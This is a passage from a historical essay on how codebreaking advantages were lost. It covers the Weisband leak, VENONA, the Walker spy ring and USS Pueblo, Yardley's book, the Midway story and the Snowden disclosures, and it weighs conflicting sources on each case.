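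Weisband was a native Russian speaker. He joined the US Army in 1942 and served under Hayes in the Mediterranean. Both men came to Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking centre near Washington, in 1944. Colleagues told the FBI that Hayes had arranged Weisband's posting and that the two seemed close. If Hayes was right in 1948 about a leak, its source was probably a man he had brought to Arlington Hall.

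Weisband advised several teams on Russian, which gave him a reason to visit them, and he often entered areas where he had no business. One colleague compared him to "a floor-walker in a department store". In an interview quoted by Gonzalez, Cecil Phillips, a codebreaker at the agency, recalled that Weisband used to sit near the secretary who typed everything important. Weisband was not on the small team working on stored KGB telegrams, but Benson and Schindler write that he looked over the shoulder of its leading linguist, Meredith Gardner, as Gardner extracted a list of atomic scientists from one of the telegrams.

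FBI agents questioned Weisband in May 1950. He denied spying, and his employers suspended him. After he failed to return to a grand jury, a court convicted him of contempt and sentenced him to a year in prison. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, which Gonzalez attributes to fear that a trial would expose further secrets. No court therefore tested the evidence that he had betrayed the codebreakers, and he died in 1967 without confessing.

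### What the KGB's files add

The most direct evidence became available after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wilson Center's *Black Notebook* contains notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, made from the service's files. One document, a March 1949 plan for handling agents in Washington, describes Weisband, under the cover name Zhora, as an especially valuable agent who had worked for the service since 1934. The KGB had left him inactive from 1945 and restored contact in February 1948.

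In the following year, according to the plan, Weisband delivered many documents about American work on Soviet ciphers and about the interception of unenciphered radio messages between Soviet institutions. The KGB learned from them that American intelligence had obtained important information about the location of Soviet forces, the production capacity of various industries, and work on atomic energy. Soviet security agencies then took "defensive measures", which the KGB believed had made American codebreaking much less effective.

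Benson and Schindler quote the same passage but date it to 1948, and they have Weisband reporting regularly from early 1945. Vassiliev's notes and Gonzalez support the later date. The chronology affects the case against Weisband. If he had been reporting since 1945, the Soviet Union waited three years before changing the ciphers. If the KGB restored contact in February 1948, the first losses came within about half a year.

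Benson and Schindler write that in July 1948 Weisband, afraid of exposure, asked his handler for Moscow to change its ciphers less quickly. He had good reason to be afraid, since codebreakers can suspect a spy among them after a run of sudden losses. Moscow does not seem to have waited, because the general staff issued its order the following month. Weisband also asked for asylum in the Soviet Union, but Moscow did not grant it until April 1950, which was too late.

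The KGB became more careful about meeting Weisband. Until August 1948 he handed over documents in person. After that he left them in dead drops, hiding places where a KGB officer could collect them, and met the officer only every six to eight weeks for instructions.

### Weisband, Philby or ordinary improvement

Weisband had the access, the losses followed soon after he resumed contact, and the KGB credited him with causing them. No other Soviet agent is known to have worked inside American codebreaking between 1945 and 1950. This evidence makes it very likely that he contributed to the losses.

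The sources do not show how much Weisband's reports contributed to the Soviet cipher changes. The KGB officers who wrote the 1949 plan had an interest in making their agent look important, and they did not name the defensive measures or the ciphers concerned. Weisband's request in July shows that he connected the changes with his own reports, but as a linguist in Washington he could not know what the Soviet cipher authorities had already planned.

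Kim Philby, an officer of Britain's foreign intelligence service who spied for the Soviet Union, is the other main suspect. According to NSA's history, he received at least GCHQ's finished reports, and he or Weisband, or both, probably warned Moscow. Philby certainly passed urgent news of this kind to the KGB, such as the defection of Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, in Canada in September 1945. But Johnson thinks that Philby and his fellow spies Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean knew the general outline of the attack on Soviet ciphers but not the technical details. Philby worked with the American codebreakers in Washington only from the autumn of 1949, after the main losses.

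A general knowledge of the American work was probably not enough to provoke changes on this scale, because the KGB already had that. In 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier for the KGB, told the FBI that the service had learned something about Arlington Hall's work on Soviet ciphers, but the Soviet Union went on using vulnerable systems for another two and a half years. Weisband could supply documents that showed which systems the Americans had broken and what they had learned from them. This is the best reason to think he did more damage than Philby in 1948.

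There is also evidence for Wenger's explanation. German codebreakers had succeeded against Soviet communications during the war, and Johnson suggests that the Soviet Union may have questioned captured German codebreakers about the weaknesses of its systems, as the Americans and British did about theirs. An army can order its messages onto landlines in a day, but designing, building and distributing a new cipher machine takes longer than the months between February and October. If the systems that appeared in 1948 included new machines, the Soviet Union must have begun work on them before Weisband delivered his first documents of that year. The early warnings of 1945 might have prompted that work, or the Soviet Union might have wanted better machines anyway.

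The KGB knew from Weisband that the Americans were reading unenciphered messages between Soviet institutions, and it knew that such work revealed industrial and atomic secrets. Yet American codebreakers went on exploiting this traffic. Either the Soviet government was not closing every gap Weisband reported, or it lacked the means to encipher so many routine telegrams.

Johnson judges that the losses may have had several causes, and that Weisband was very likely one of them. On that view, better systems were probably already on their way, and Moscow learned from Weisband's documents which old ones to abandon first. This would reconcile Hayes and Wenger, since the Soviet security programme would have supplied the new ciphers and the leak would have made it urgent to introduce them. Without the Soviet plans, it is impossible to say by how many months or years Weisband shortened the codebreaking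 advantage.

### Plain language and traffic analysis

Soviet ministries, research institutes and factories exchanged a growing number of unenciphered telegrams. Many went by radioprinter, a teleprinter connected by radio instead of wire. The Soviet equipment used an unusual code, and early American interceptors recorded it as a wavy line on paper tape, which someone had to read by eye. Army and Navy engineers used a little over $200,000 to build machines in the basement of Arlington Hall that could handle up to nine channels and print the Cyrillic letters directly.

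A single telegram about a factory's supplies revealed little, but thousands of them together were valuable. From January 1948 the Army Security Agency issued reports listing Soviet economic organizations with their officials, locations, activities and superiors, which analysts could expand using later telegrams. NSA's history credits this work with showing American intelligence how large and centralized the Soviet planned economy was.

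The Army had 16 Russian linguists working on plain-language traffic in December 1947 and 111 a year later. This work began before the ciphers were lost, though the losses made it more important. British codebreakers had set up a plain-language section in September 1946. In April 1948 they proposed a joint effort with the Americans, and a conference in London approved the plan in July, before the general staff's order. The partners were lucky to have begun early, because they could not have trained dozens of Russian linguists in the few months over which the ciphers were lost.

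Traffic analysis survived as well. The number of Americans doing it on Soviet targets rose from 104 to 156 during 1948, and GCHQ's analysts worked out that some Soviet air defence networks were subordinate to others they had previously placed on the same level. By the end of the year, Washington could learn of Soviet flights in Europe within a few hours of the Soviets scheduling them. But patterns of radio activity and telegrams about factories could not replace a general's enciphered orders, which might reveal an intention before anyone acted on it.

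### VENONA after the changes

The new ciphers of 1948 did not affect Venona, because its codebreakers were working on stored wartime telegrams. KGB clerks had turned each telegram into numbers with a codebook and then added digits from a one-time pad. In 1943 Lieutenant Richard Hallock's team at Arlington Hall put the beginnings and endings of about 5,000 messages onto punched cards and searched them for signs that two clerks had used the same digits. The team found the first sign in October.

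Johnson traces the mistake to the German invasion of 1941, when the KGB's pad factory, presumably under pressure, printed some pages twice. It sent the copies to widely separated offices, which did not know that others had the same pages. The codebreakers never found a page used more than twice, so they could compare only two messages at a time, the minimum the method required.

Removing the pad digits revealed only code numbers, whose meanings Gardner had to deduce without having seen the codebook. He broke into the code through words that the book did not contain, such as foreign names. To send one, a KGB clerk sent a number meaning "spell", then the word in pieces, then a number meaning "end spell". Once Gardner had recognized these two markers, he knew where to look for names and English words. By April 1949 he and his colleagues had worked out 4,144 meanings, about half of those they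 eventually recovered, according to Benson.

Knowing how the system worked did not help much without the reused pages. Gouzenko, the clerk who defected in Canada, explained the military intelligence service's version in detail and brought the original texts of some enciphered messages. Arlington Hall still could not read that traffic because it lacked the digits from the pads.

According to CIA's *Venona*, the codebreakers eventually deciphered parts of more than 2,900 telegrams sent from 1940 to 1948. Johnson says that most of the deciphered telegrams came from the Army's files for 1944 and 1945, but the link between Canberra and Moscow was an exception. Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* explains that the Soviet Union failed to replace the faulty pads in Canberra, so the link stayed vulnerable until 1948. The codebreakers lost access to it in the same year as the military ciphers, which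 contributed to the legend of Black Friday.

The KGB learned about Venona, at least in outline, from Weisband and later from Philby, who followed the work as Britain's liaison officer in Washington. This gave it a chance to rescue the agents the telegrams exposed. The decrypts mentioned a source called Homer, and by 1951 the FBI suspected that he was Donald Maclean, a former official at the British embassy in Washington. Philby warned Maclean, who escaped to Moscow with Burgess. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the Soviet Union secrets of the atomic bomb, did not escape. A decrypt led investigators to him, and he confessed.

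Each translation took one person roughly a year, and the work continued until 1980. It was useful despite being slow, because many of the agents mentioned in the telegrams were still alive and some still had access to secrets.

### Korea and the founding of NSA

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and signals intelligence gave Washington no warning, a failure Gonzalez blames on Weisband. North Korea received most of its military equipment from the Soviet Union, so codebreakers who could still read Soviet military messages would probably have noticed the shipments. American leaders would then have had time to consider their options, and might have avoided the war.

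The first step of this argument is plausible, but it assumes that the ciphers would have stayed readable until 1950 if Weisband had kept silent. If Soviet cipher authorities were about to replace them anyway, the United States lost months of access in 1948 because of him, but his disclosure may have made no difference by the time of the invasion. Large weapons shipments would also have been ambiguous evidence, because a state that fears attack imports weapons too. The loss of the ciphers made a warning less likely, but the claim that Weisband prevented one is too strong.

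The losses' effect on how American codebreaking was organized is easier to trace, though they were not the only reason for the changes. A board under Admiral Earl Stone began studying a merger of the services' codebreaking agencies on 25 August 1948, by coincidence the day of the Soviet order. Defense Department officials hoped a merger would save money, and some policymakers thought a single agency would do better against centrally controlled Soviet ciphers. The result was the Armed Forces Security Agency, founded in 1949.

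After the shock of the Korean War, a committee under the lawyer George Brownell recommended a stronger central agency. According to Johnson, the story of Black Friday influenced the committee, which wanted a renewed attack on Soviet ciphers and a central authority for security. NSA was formed in November 1952. Its first professional head of security was Wesley Reynolds, the FBI officer who had told Clarke about Weisband.

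## Stolen keys: the Walker ring and the US Navy, 1967 to 1985

William Weisband warned the Soviet Union that Americans were reading its ciphers. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, sold it the keys to American ciphers, so Soviet codebreakers did not have to find weaknesses in them.

### Why keys were worth more than machines

The US Navy protected its messages with several machines. Operators used the KL-47, a rotor machine similar to Enigma, to encipher messages before sending them. The KW-7 was electronic and enciphered two-way teletype links automatically. About 38,000 KW-7s were built, according to Crypto Museum. The KW-37 protected the fleet broadcasts, one-way streams of messages from shore stations to all the ships in an area.

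NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, written in early 1969 after North Korea had captured several machines, explains that the KW-7's designers intended it for forward units and anticipated its capture. Losing a machine did not directly affect the security of American messages, but it gave an enemy "an immediate means to exploit any key lists" it might acquire.

Those keys were pieces of paper. Operators set up the KL-47 and KW-7 from printed lists, and each day they put a new card into the KW-37. According to NSA's figures, one broadcast from the Philippines carried about 16,300 messages in November 1967, and the Navy had distributed 1,300 copies of the broadcast's key cards. An enemy with a working receiver, a recording of the broadcast and photographs of one set of cards could have read all of that month's messages.

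The ciphers could probably withstand mathematical attack, but a declassified NSA history at the National Archives records that the KW-7 and KW-37 could become vulnerable if the Navy sent too much traffic on one network. The Navy routinely sent six times the safe volume. It is not known whether Soviet codebreakers ever exploited this, but they did not need to for messages encrypted with a stolen key.

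### What Walker and Whitworth supplied

In October 1967 Walker was a watch officer at the Atlantic Fleet's submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and was short of money. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010), he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with a list of the next month's KL-47 settings. Boris Solomatin, the KGB's station chief, already had some NSA papers from another spy, and he could tell the list was genuine by comparing its markings and format with theirs. He spent two hours alone with Walker and gave him a few thousand dollars.

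Solomatin, Walker and Oleg Kalugin, the KGB officer who first managed the case, all said this visit took place in October 1967, and they were in the best position to know. Crypto Museum instead dates the start of Walker's spying to December 1967, and the NSA history dates his first contact to January 1968.

Walker's job made it easy to copy keys. Custodians had 72 hours to destroy a key after it expired, and Walker copied the key cards before destroying them. Every few months he left the copies at a dead drop near Washington.

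Expired keys were still valuable because the Soviet Union had been recording American naval transmissions, and each delivery of keys let its codebreakers read part of the backlog. But a key worked for only one network and one period, so the KGB needed a constant supply. If nobody copied a month's key, that month's messages stayed unreadable.

The KGB's plan allowed only two drops a year, so a key could be six months old before anyone in Moscow saw it. Walker could have shortened the delay by selling keys that were not yet in use, as he did on his first visit. He later claimed that the KGB told him to avoid future keys and that the Navy guarded old ones much less closely. Walker had reasons to play down the damage, but the NSA history also describes the operation as based on used KW-7 keys. After leaving the Navy, Walker offered to deliver more often, but the KGB refused.

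After Walker retired in 1976, the ring got its new keys from Jerry Whitworth, a friend and fellow radioman. The sources disagree about when Whitworth joined. Smith thinks he may have joined as early as 1971. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Radioman's Sentence for Espionage Is Upheld* cites a court record that Walker had been selling secrets for six years when Whitworth joined, which points to 1973 or 1974. The U.S. Naval Institute says Whitworth was active by the summer of 1975. The two later dates are compatible if he agreed to spy before he made his first delivery.

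The two men supplied keys for the KL-47, KW-7, KW-37 and other systems, as well as technical manuals and copies of messages. How much they could copy depended on where the Navy posted them. During a training assignment in San Diego, Walker had less access to top-secret papers and relied on a classified library. Whitworth found it harder to photograph documents at a communications centre in Alameda, California, than aboard ship, until Walker bought a van for him to use near work. Smith writes that the Soviet Union could decipher Navy communications from 1967 to 1984, but its coverage was probably uneven.

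### The capture of USS Pueblo

On 23 January 1968 North Korean forces seized USS Pueblo, an American ship gathering signals intelligence off their coast. The crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the cipher machines, and attacked them with sledgehammers and fire axes in a cramped room. On deck, other crewmen tore up and burned keys until North Korean gunfire mortally wounded one man and injured several more. NSA later thought it highly probable that the North Koreans could assemble at least one working KW-7, one KW-37 receiver and one KG-14, a device that added channels to the fleet broadcast.

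Pueblo was also carrying many keys that it should already have destroyed. Navy rules set deadlines of 15 December for November's keys and 15 January for December's. The Navy had mailed a list authorizing their destruction, but the Post Office had returned it undelivered. NSA could not determine which keys the crew had burned, so it assumed that North Korea had captured them all.

| System | Machines aboard | Messages exposed, November and December 1967 |
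|---|---|---|
| KL-47 | 1 | About 4,100 |
| KW-7 | 2 | Not counted; mostly "high" volume |
| KW-37 | 3 receivers | About 92,000 |
| KG-14 | 4 | About 21,000 |

These figures add up to about 117,000 messages without the KW-7. North Korea could not have recorded so much traffic itself, but NSA knew that the Soviet Union was intercepting American communications on a massive scale.

The day after the capture, the Navy ordered everyone with the same January keys for the KL-47, KW-7 and KW-37 to stop using them. It also replaced the keys for later months. But officials assumed that the crew had destroyed the older keys on time, so nobody reviewed the November and December messages to see what they might reveal. NSA learned that this was wrong only after North Korea released the crew in December 1968.

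Walker had already been selling keys for more than a year when NSA assessed the threat from the captured machines. NSA judged that the machines posed a minimal threat by themselves and that an enemy was unlikely to obtain keys to use with them, though it did not rule this out. Pueblo had also carried documents describing how the Navy distributed and stored its keys, and NSA expected communist attempts to acquire keys to intensify.

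It is still uncertain whether Soviet codebreakers used Pueblo's machines with Walker's keys. According to the National Security Archive, an aircraft carried almost 800 pounds of cargo from North Korea to Moscow a few days after the seizure, and American officials speculated that some of it came from the ship. Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) cites NSA sources who said that Soviet technicians examined the captured material and took several electronic components back to the Soviet Union. The National Archives history reports no direct evidence that a KW-7 reached a Soviet research centre south of Moscow, but describes the indirect evidence as ample.

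In a rebuttal summarized in *USS Pueblo and crypto*, a mailing-list discussion, Pueblo's captain, Lloyd Bucher, argued that the Soviet Union already knew enough to use Walker's keys without the ship's machines. Some of NSA's findings support him. American forces had already lost eight KW-7s in Southeast Asia, and NSA presumed that four were compromised. It also thought the Soviets very probably knew how the KL-47 worked. Rijmenants (2025), in *History TSEC/KL-7*, describes how two American warrant officers independently sold them the design of the KL-7, which NSA considered functionally identical to the KL-47. Pueblo may well have helped the Soviets with the KW-7, but they had other ways to learn about these machines.

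Archival evidence weighs against a more dramatic theory, that the Soviet Union had North Korea seize the ship to obtain KW-7. Christensen's *Review of Act of War* traces a television documentary's version of the theory to an interview with Kalugin. Radchenko's *The Soviet Union and the North Korean Seizure of the USS Pueblo* found that the capture was an unwelcome surprise to the Soviet leaders. Premier Aleksei Kosygin complained that they had learned of it from the press, and they feared that North Korea would drag them into a war. Party and foreign ministry records cannot exclude a secret KGB request, but it is hard to believe that the KGB would have risked war with the United States without the Soviet leaders' knowledge for a machine that it might have obtained elsewhere.

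NSA kept the KW-7 in service because so many units relied on it. According to Station HYPO, the agency issued a modified version and assumed that daily key changes would keep messages secure. Kerckhoffs had recommended relying on secret keys in this way, and it would have worked if the keys had stayed secret. Walker sold the Soviets the manual for the modified machine as well.

### What the Soviet Union gained

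A month after the FBI arrested the ring in May 1985, Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, said the service had the problem "bounded" and could leave it behind. That summer Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who had defected, told the FBI that Walker's information had enabled the KGB to decipher over a million messages. Smith calculated in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Ultra and Walkers*, an earlier version of his article, that this averaged more than 160 messages a day for 17 years.

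Yurchenko's evidence was second-hand, because the KGB had told him about the case only so that he could investigate how Walker had been caught. He went back to the Soviet Union in November 1985. He had also said that thousands of people had worked on the material, but in 1994 a Russian who said he had headed the work told American intelligence that he had a staff of 25 and produced little each day. The Russian knew of no other group working on it.

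The two accounts conflict more over staff than over messages. Twenty-five people deciphering 160 messages a day would each have handled six or seven, which is plausible if a machine set to the right key did the deciphering. NSA has never confirmed Yurchenko's total.

A million messages would also have been a small share of what the Navy sent. The networks whose November 1967 keys were aboard Pueblo carried about 100,000 messages that month, not counting KW-7 traffic. At that rate, a million messages would be ten months' traffic out of 17 years. This comparison is rough because Walker and Whitworth had access to different networks at different times, but it fits Smith's view that many more than a million messages were vulnerable. It also fits the NSA history's suggestion that an inefficient Soviet bureaucracy may have exploited only a fraction of them.

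The Americans could not find out which messages the Soviets had read. Rear Admiral William Studeman, a former director of naval intelligence, inferred in his testimony that they probably included messages about ships' locations and operations, naval intelligence, and plans and procedures. NSA thought it unlikely that the Soviets had read the messages of the Navy's own codebreaking units, which used different keys.

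Smith pointed out that the months-long delay limited the messages' tactical value, but Solomatin described a longer-term benefit. In an interview nearly ten years after the arrests, he said that Walker's information had helped the KGB to "understand and study how your military actually thinks". Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, concluded that the Soviet Union had made significant gains in naval warfare because of Walker.

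A senior KGB official told Yurchenko that in wartime the information would have been "devastating" to the United States, according to a counterintelligence history reproduced by Cipher Machines and Cryptology. For that, the Soviets would have needed keys faster, because a fleet in battle needs to know where the enemy is that day, and Soviet admirals could not have learned this from expired keys delivered twice a year.

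The same problem affects the claims about Vietnam. Kalugin maintained that North Vietnam benefited from Walker's intelligence, and others have claimed that it used Soviet information to anticipate B-52 strikes. Walker certainly had access to relevant keys. He served in the war zone aboard the supply ship Niagara Falls, and after many denials he admitted selling keys for Nestor, which protected tactical radio conversations there. But no one could have used expired keys to anticipate an air strike, and in 1972 Walker had to fly from Vietnam to the United States to make one delivery. The B-52 claim therefore requires that the KGB had current or future keys for the right networks and passed on what it read in time.

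Solomatin, who helped decide what intelligence the Soviet Union gave its allies, said that the KGB shared little with Hanoi, and only in the most general terms, to avoid exposing Walker. This is a sensible reason, but Solomatin also had an interest in denying that his agent had helped to kill Americans.

Smith speculates that the Soviets may have warned Hanoi about the American raid on the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam, where the rescuers found no prisoners. He adds that the Soviets might have been unwilling to risk such a valuable source, and that Hanoi may have had its own warning.

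### American suspicions before 1985

American officials had general evidence that the Soviet Union was buying keys. In the late 1960s the KGB set up a department to recruit foreign code clerks, and NSA received information that 20 KGB officers were targeting North Americans full time. NSA's history concludes that the Soviets must already have recruited Americans with access to keys. A study led by David Boak, then in charge of communications security at NSA, found that keys were highly vulnerable and urged better protection.

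NSA was also worried about the overloaded KW-7 networks. Its engineers doubted that the Navy would reduce the traffic, so they began designing a circuit board to make the machine safe at the existing volume. The board would have helped against mathematical attacks on the cipher, but not against someone who had the key.

Richard Haver, one of the Navy's most experienced analysts of the Soviet fleet, began to see signs in the early 1970s that "something was wrong". Soviet intelligence ships turned up at the right place and time to watch American exercises and weapons tests. Soviet forces reacted with surprising calm to American operations near their coasts. Soviet ships, submarines and aircraft also improved faster than American analysts had predicted. Haver sometimes wondered privately about the security of American communications, but he had no proof.

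Each sign had another possible explanation. Investigators who looked into a suspected leak usually blamed careless talk in public places, or patterns in supply movements that Soviet analysts could have pieced together. Smith suggests that NSA, like the German service that investigated Enigma, may have been biased against finding fault with systems it was responsible for. Replacing the Navy's cipher systems worldwide would also have been very expensive, and nobody could justify the cost without firm evidence.

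New ciphers would not have solved the problem, because, as Smith points out, Walker and Whitworth would have passed the changes to the Soviets. In 1942 the German navy accidentally shut out Bletchley Park by changing its cipher. The US Navy could have shut out the Soviets that way only if a change also put its keys out of the spies' reach.

The Navy's audits of keys could not have exposed the copying, because an audit counts documents and a photographed key list is still in the safe. In an abstract quoted in Whitecaps' *Master's thesis analysis of spy case* (2005), US Army major Laura Heath concluded that too many people had access to keys and that audits could not detect illicit copying "even in theory". She also found that background investigations were cursory and often late. Walker got past one such check by forging papers showing that his clearance had been renewed.

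Former Navy communicators commenting on Schneier on Security (2005) criticized Heath's thesis for saying that the Navy protected the fleet broadcasts with the KW-7 rather than the KW-37. They were right, but the mistake does not affect her argument about copying, because the ring sold keys for both machines.

### How the ring ended

Whitworth left the Navy in October 1983, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. *Whitworth Receives 365 Years for Spying*, a newspaper report, also gives 1983. Smith's later article gives 1984, but his earlier one ends the Soviet access in 1983. Whitworth took a foot-high stack of documents to go on selling, but he could no longer copy new keys. Walker had meanwhile recruited his son Michael, who copied more than 1,500 documents while working in the administration office of the aircraft carrier Nimitz. Michael is not known to have supplied keys.

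The Soviet Union therefore probably lost its access to new Navy messages well over a year before the FBI caught anyone. It could still use the old keys to decrypt messages it had already recorded. The Navy did not know at the time that the Soviets had ever had this access.

In May 1984 Whitworth wrote anonymously to the FBI in San Francisco, signing as "RUS" and offering to reveal secrets. He then lost his nerve, and the FBI could not trace him. Walker's former wife, Barbara, provided the information that led to the arrests. She had found classified documents in a grocery bag within a year of Walker's first visit to the embassy, and he had taken her along to a dead drop. The KGB had warned him from the beginning to tell his family nothing, but he later recruited his brother and son and tried to recruit his daughter Laura. Laura eventually persuaded her mother to go to the authorities.

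An FBI agent interviewed Barbara Walker on 29 November 1984, noted that she drank a large glass of vodka during the conversation, and recommended no further action. A month later, a supervisor making a routine check of inactive files noticed the report and sent it to the Norfolk office. Agents there asked NSA to help them interpret John Walker's Navy record. NSA replied that if he was a spy, the United States had a big problem.

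The FBI tapped Walker's telephones. On 19 May 1985, agents followed him to a country road in Maryland, where he left a package containing 127 classified documents from the Nimitz. They arrested him at his motel early the next morning.

### What the Navy changed

The most direct response was two-person control, which the government decided to emphasize in 1988. One retired Navy cryptologist recalled on the blog Schneier on Security that his colleagues were split into two groups, one with the combination to a safe's outer lock and the other with the combination to the inner lock, which made shifts hard to arrange. Walker could have beaten this system only by recruiting a colleague or finding a careless one, and either would have increased the risk of exposure.

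NSA also sped up its plans to deliver keys electronically. A machine that receives its key over a protected link doesn't need a printed key list, which a clerk could photograph. The KG-84, which could receive keys this way, replaced most KW-7s from 1988, though Crypto Museum notes that some stayed in service until 1992.

To deal with the overloading, NSA hurried its modifications to the KW-7, and the Navy divided its two large networks into smaller ones, which also meant that a stolen key would expose fewer messages. Walter Deeley, NSA's head of communications security, brought back a special clearance for people who handled cipher material. They had to take a lie-detector test to get it, though Deeley was not sure he had the authority to require it.

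## Publication: from Yardley's book to the Snowden disclosures

John Walker's keys stayed useful to the Soviet Union because the US Navy did not know it had them. A published secret reaches the target, its allies and every rival at once, and the holder knows exactly when. That ought to make the effect of a publication easy to measure, but targets are often changing their ciphers already. Historians still disagree about two early American cases, in which private citizens revealed codebreaking that their government wanted hidden. (Governments have also published decrypts deliberately.)

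### Yardley's book, 1931

Herbert Yardley ran the first American peacetime codebreaking bureau, which the Army and the State Department set up in 1919. Its best-known success came at the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922. Japan demanded seven tons of battleships for every ten that the United States had. Yardley's staff decoded a telegram showing that Tokyo would accept six if pressed, so the American negotiators kept pressing. In 1929 the State Department stopped paying for the bureau, and Yardley lost his job just as the Depression began. In June 1931 he published *The American Black Chamber*, which described the bureau's methods and printed some of the decoded messages.

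Japanese newspapers serialized the book, and critics attacked the foreign minister, Baron Shidehara. He had been ambassador in Washington during the conference and had not changed the code. According to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, an NSA history, the ministry's communications department asked in August for permission to buy 138 copies to warn embassies and legations about their codes. Soon afterwards the ministry began replacing its hand systems with a cipher machine. In October the US Navy reported that it could no longer follow a foreign navy's activity because the systems had "undergone a complete change".

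The dates cast doubt on the NSA history's claim that the book also caused the Navy's loss. Safford (1952), in *A Brief History of Communications Intelligence in the United States*, writes that Japan replaced its naval code on 1 December 1930, six months before the book appeared. This may well be the change the Navy was reporting. The US Navy had been reading the old code because American agents had opened a safe at the Japanese consulate in New York and photographed the codebook.

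It is less clear whether the book led countries to change their diplomatic ciphers. NSA's *Herbert Yardley* (2018) states that it prompted some nations to change their codes. Kahn's biography of Yardley, *The Reader of Gentlemen's Mail* (2008), rejects the charge. Times Higher Education's *Gambler, thief and rotter, but no traitor* (2005) summarizes Kahn's reason, which is that Japan was already moving to machines and would have changed its codes anyway. Still, the 138 copies suggest that the ministry took the book seriously, and the book probably hastened a change that was already coming.

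Kahn also argues that the book helped American codebreakers. Johnson (2004), in a review also called *The Reader of Gentlemen's Mail*, summarizes his argument that Japan might otherwise have kept its old codes until just before the war, and that the Americans would then have met their first Japanese diplomatic machine too late to break it in time. Frank Rowlett, who led the team that broke Purple, Japan's main diplomatic machine during the war, agreed. Nedved (2023), in *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*, quotes his view that the disclosures "helped us a lot more than it hurt us". The argument is plausible because Purple resembled an earlier machine that the Army had already solved, but nobody in 1931 could have counted on the disclosures helping.

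Japan may have known about the bureau's work before the public did. Johnson accepts as authentic a Japanese memorandum of June 1931 about a $7,000 payment to Yardley for decrypts, apparently made in 1930. Nedved finds no solid evidence that Yardley willingly gave Japan intelligence. If the sale took place, Japan already knew about the bureau's work, but the ministry moved to machines only after the book embarrassed it in public.

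Japan's security still had gaps. Safford writes that the US Navy continued to get Japanese diplomatic ciphers and keys from the safe in New York until 1938 or 1939, though not those for the cipher machines.

### The Midway story, 1942

On 7 June 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, the Chicago Tribune reported that the US Navy had known of the Japanese plan in advance. The story named four Japanese aircraft carriers and described how the fleet was organized. Prados (2017) explains that the story's details, including its mistakes, matched a secret dispatch that Admiral Chester Nimitz had sent on 31 May, based on decoded Japanese messages. The Tribune's correspondent, Stanley Johnston, had learned of its contents aboard a transport carrying survivors of a sunken American carrier.

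The story did not mention codebreaking, but on 5 July the broadcaster Walter Winchell told listeners that intercepted messages had twice changed the fate of the civilized world. The government then added to the publicity by trying to prosecute the Tribune. Admiral Ernest King, the Navy's commander, feared that a trial would keep the subject in the news and refused to let intelligence officers testify. The grand jury, which never heard why the story mattered, declined to indict anyone. In early September a congressman told the House of Representatives that the story had shown Japan its naval code was broken. Dominion's *Enemy's Lost Code* (1942) reported the speech to New Zealand newspaper readers.

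The congressman said that Japan had changed the code three days after the story appeared, but American codebreakers recorded the change on 15 August, ten weeks after the story. The old cipher had been in use for only two months, and U.S. Naval Institute (2007) reports that the codebreakers needed nearly four months of round-the-clock work to read the new version. According to *United States Cryptologic History*, the Navy's codebreakers in Washington insisted that the timing was no coincidence, because Japan also changed virtually all its other codes and ciphers.

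Two months was not unusually short, however. In JN-25, the main Japanese naval code, operators replaced words with numbers and then added further digits from a second book. Oleson (2021) records that the navy replaced the book of digits about six months after December 1940, then in August 1941 and on 4 December 1941. One of those intervals was also only about two months, before anyone had published anything. The navy also had another reason to make a change in August 1942. American marines had landed on Guadalcanal on 7 August, and after losing its garrison there, the navy would have had to assume that the garrison's codebooks were lost too.

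The Tribune story probably did not cause the change to JN-25. The historian Elliot Carlson concluded that it had no connection with any of the changes. In *1942 Tribune story implied Americans cracked Japanese code* (Rosenberg-Douglas, 2017), he argues that Japanese leaders would have replaced JN-25 with a completely different system if they had known it was broken, whereas they kept revising it until the end of the war. This is good evidence that they never learned the truth, although a vaguer suspicion might still have led the navy to issue new codebooks as a precaution. But no Japanese document is known to link the change to the story, and an FBI study found that Japanese officials awaiting repatriation from the United States had had very little access to newspapers.

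### What the Snowden documents revealed

Edward Snowden's documents described many programmes, and newspapers published them over months. How an advantage ends depends on how each kind of access worked, because a defence against one could be useless against another.

On 6 June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post described PRISM, through which NSA obtained data from nine American internet companies, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress had added in 2008, analysts chose the accounts of foreigners outside the United States, and the companies had to hand over the contents. Google could read the messages on its own servers, so NSA did not need to break the encryption between Google and its users.

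In October the Washington Post reported that NSA and its British partner, GCHQ, were also tapping the private cables between Google's data centres, and between Yahoo's. Users' messages were encrypted on their way to Google, but Google's servers then removed the encryption and copied the data in readable form to other centres over leased cables. An NSA sketch marked where the encryption was removed and included a smiling face. According to another document, NSA received more than 181 million records from this programme, MUSCULAR, in one 30-day period.

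The documents on encryption alarmed cryptographers most. In September the Guardian, the New York Times and ProPublica revealed Bullrun, an NSA programme for defeating the encryption that protected commerce and private messages online. The NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a project to influence the design of commercial products. The agency's methods included putting weaknesses into products and standards, obtaining companies' keys and breaking into computers to read messages before they were encrypted.

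In 2013 intelligence officials asked the newspapers not to publish, because foreign targets might switch to other encryption. The editors published but left out some details, including most of the names of affected products. Readers learned that NSA could defeat much common encryption, but usually not which kinds, so a cautious target had to suspect nearly everything. Soviet officials, by contrast, could have used Weisband's documents in 1948 to decide which ciphers to replace first.

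### Companies encrypt by default

In 2012 Google approved a plan to encrypt the links between its data centres, which the agencies tapped. It sped up the work in June 2013, after the PRISM stories but before anyone outside the agencies knew about MUSCULAR. Yahoo finished encrypting its own links in March 2014. Taps on the encrypted links yielded scrambled data, so the agencies probably lost their access, or at least found it much harder to use.

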